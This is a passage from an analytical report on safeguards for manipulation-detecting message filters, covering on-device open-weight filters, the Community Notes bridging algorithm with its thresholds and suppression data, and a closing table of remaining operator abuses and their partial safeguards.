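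Small teams can also reuse other people's work. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) describes a prototype labelling service that copies notes from X onto Bluesky posts making the same claim. Of the 340 claims studied, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. In a test on new posts, 72.6% of the system's matches were correct. That is impressive for a three-person team, but more than a quarter of the matches were wrong, and any mistake in an original note would spread to a second network.

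### A filter on the user's own device

Users gain the most control by running a filter themselves. If a model has open weights, anyone can download it and run it without the developer's help. The developer then can't change that copy remotely, read the user's mail or hide something at an official's request. Auditors can test the exact model that users have. Researchers have started to check whether such models are good enough. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares them with Bluesky's labels.

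A filter on the user's device, like Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension, can work only with what other services deliver. It can't restore a message that the mail service has already discarded.

A model that never changes soon misses new scams. Open weights also let a persuader test messages in private on an exact copy of the filter. Suppose the filter catches 95% of manipulative messages and a persuader writes 45 versions of one appeal. If each version's chance of getting through were independent of the others, at least one would get through 90% of the time. A persuader can also test versions against a closed filter, but the operator may notice the attempts and close the accounts.

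A user could reduce both problems by combining a fixed model for filtering opinion with a frequently updated list of known scams. Fraudsters would have to keep adapting as the list changed, and nobody could quietly change how the filter treats politics. Few people would set this up themselves, so it would protect the public only if a phone maker or a popular mail app made it the default.

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

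Another way to limit an operator's power is to require that people who usually disagree with each other approve its labels. Community Notes does this with a statistical model, which Laprevotte describes in detail.

A contributor proposes a note on a post, and other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then fits a model to all the ratings, in which the expected rating is

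r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a common baseline and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The rater and the note have positions fᵤ and fₙ on a line between two camps, which the software estimates from the pattern of ratings, not from anyone's stated politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness that neither generosity nor camp explains.

If a note strongly favours one camp, with fₙ = 0.8, the model's predicted rating is 0.56 higher for a supporter at +0.7 than for a neutral person, and 0.56 lower for an opponent at −0.7. Praise therefore adds a lot to iₙ when it comes from the opponent but little when it comes from the supporter.

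X publishes a note if iₙ reaches 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks. The software recalculates the scores every hour, and X can withdraw a note for two weeks after someone writes it.

The model also starts each note with the equivalent of about nine ratings of zero, so that a few friends can't publish one by themselves. If a note's ratings average 0.5 after the adjustments for generosity and camp, it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, because 0.5 × 36/45 = 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had failed only the test on iₙ, and a third had high enough averages but too few ratings.

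Most notes therefore never appear, and the rest often appear late. X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data, or 10.7%, from November 2025 to August 2026. Notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours, but a typical post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. Of the notes that X displayed up to July 2024, 30.2% later disappeared, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). Engadget reported in *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* that Meta had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025.

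The requirement stops one camp, or a biased team at the company, from attaching notes to the other camp's posts, but it makes notes easy to suppress. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. He proposes also publishing any note whose support is stronger than that of several earlier published notes. This would have added 35,945 notes and reduced suppression to 5.6%, but it would have let the five accounts publish 17.7% of their targets.

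The Oversight Board warns that a model that divides people into only two camps can overlook divisions of religion, caste or language. If the majority on both sides shares a prejudice against a minority, a misleading note about that minority can pass as a consensus.

Community Notes is too slow to screen messages as they arrive, but an operator could use the same method to approve its filter's rules. People from both camps could take a week to rate a new definition of manipulation, though a warning about a new scam can't wait that long. The operator would still run the model and set its thresholds, so it would have to publish the code and ratings, as X does.

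### Which abuses remain

The gaps in the last column are mostly cases where the operator controls the evidence or where people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

| Abuse | Safeguards that help most | What they don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Silently hiding true messages | Warnings, a removal log that auditors test, one-step recovery | Messages that another service discarded before the filter saw them |
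| Blocking more of one camp's honest messages | Paired audits and samples of real mail | Small differences, and messages whose honesty the camps dispute |
| Extending a fraud filter to opinion | Separate switches, change logs, a fixed model on the device | Opinion rules under the fraud heading, and defaults that most people keep |
| Hiding messages for a government | Public labels, dated rule changes, several independent filters | Private pressure on a model or list that all the filters share |
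| Favouring the operator's own business | Audits with competitors' messages, easy switching | Definitions of manipulation that happen to suit the operator, and filters bundled with a personal agent |
| Ignoring complaints | Appeals with reasons, outside dispute bodies | Senders without an account, urgent messages, and decisions the operator can disregard |
| Letting one camp write the rules | Agreement across camps | Minorities outside the two camps, and true claims that one camp always rejects |
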